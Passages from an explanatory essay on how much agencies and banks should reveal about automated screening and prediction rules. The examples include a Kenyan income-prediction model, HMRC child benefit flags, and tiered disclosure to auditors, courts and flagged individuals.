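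A rule designed to withstand gaming can limit the damage from a leak. In Kenya, such a rule did no worse than the standard rule while both were secret, and publishing it raised the error by $0.42, compared with $0.86 for the standard rule. An agency that intends to keep its rule secret therefore has good reason to design it as if it might become public.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. The families who lost their child benefit could object because HMRC told them which trip had raised doubts, and they could prove HMRC wrong by showing that the booking had been cancelled. Someone told only that a computer flagged her doesn't know what to disprove. European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions, but that phrase doesn't specify how much an agency must reveal.

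Outsiders need more than a model's formula to check its predictions. Lighthouse Reports (2026) investigated a model that Kenya's health authority uses to predict people's incomes from answers about how they live. The government had published the formula, but not the details of the indicators or the household survey used to train the model, so the journalists had to request them. With the formula alone, they could have calculated predictions but not compared them with people's real incomes. They concluded that the system overcharged the poorest Kenyans and undercharged the wealthiest.

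An agency can disclose different amounts about a screening rule to different people. Auditors and courts can examine the whole rule and its training data in confidence. The agency can publish the rule's error rates, which are of little help to a fraudster, and tell a flagged person which facts about her it relied on. Explaining a flag is harder for a bank that suspects laundering, because it is not allowed to tell the customer that it has reported her, and naming the suspicious transfer would teach a real launderer what to avoid. If the rule relies on signs that are hard to fake, the agency can explain it more easily, since knowing about them helps offenders less.
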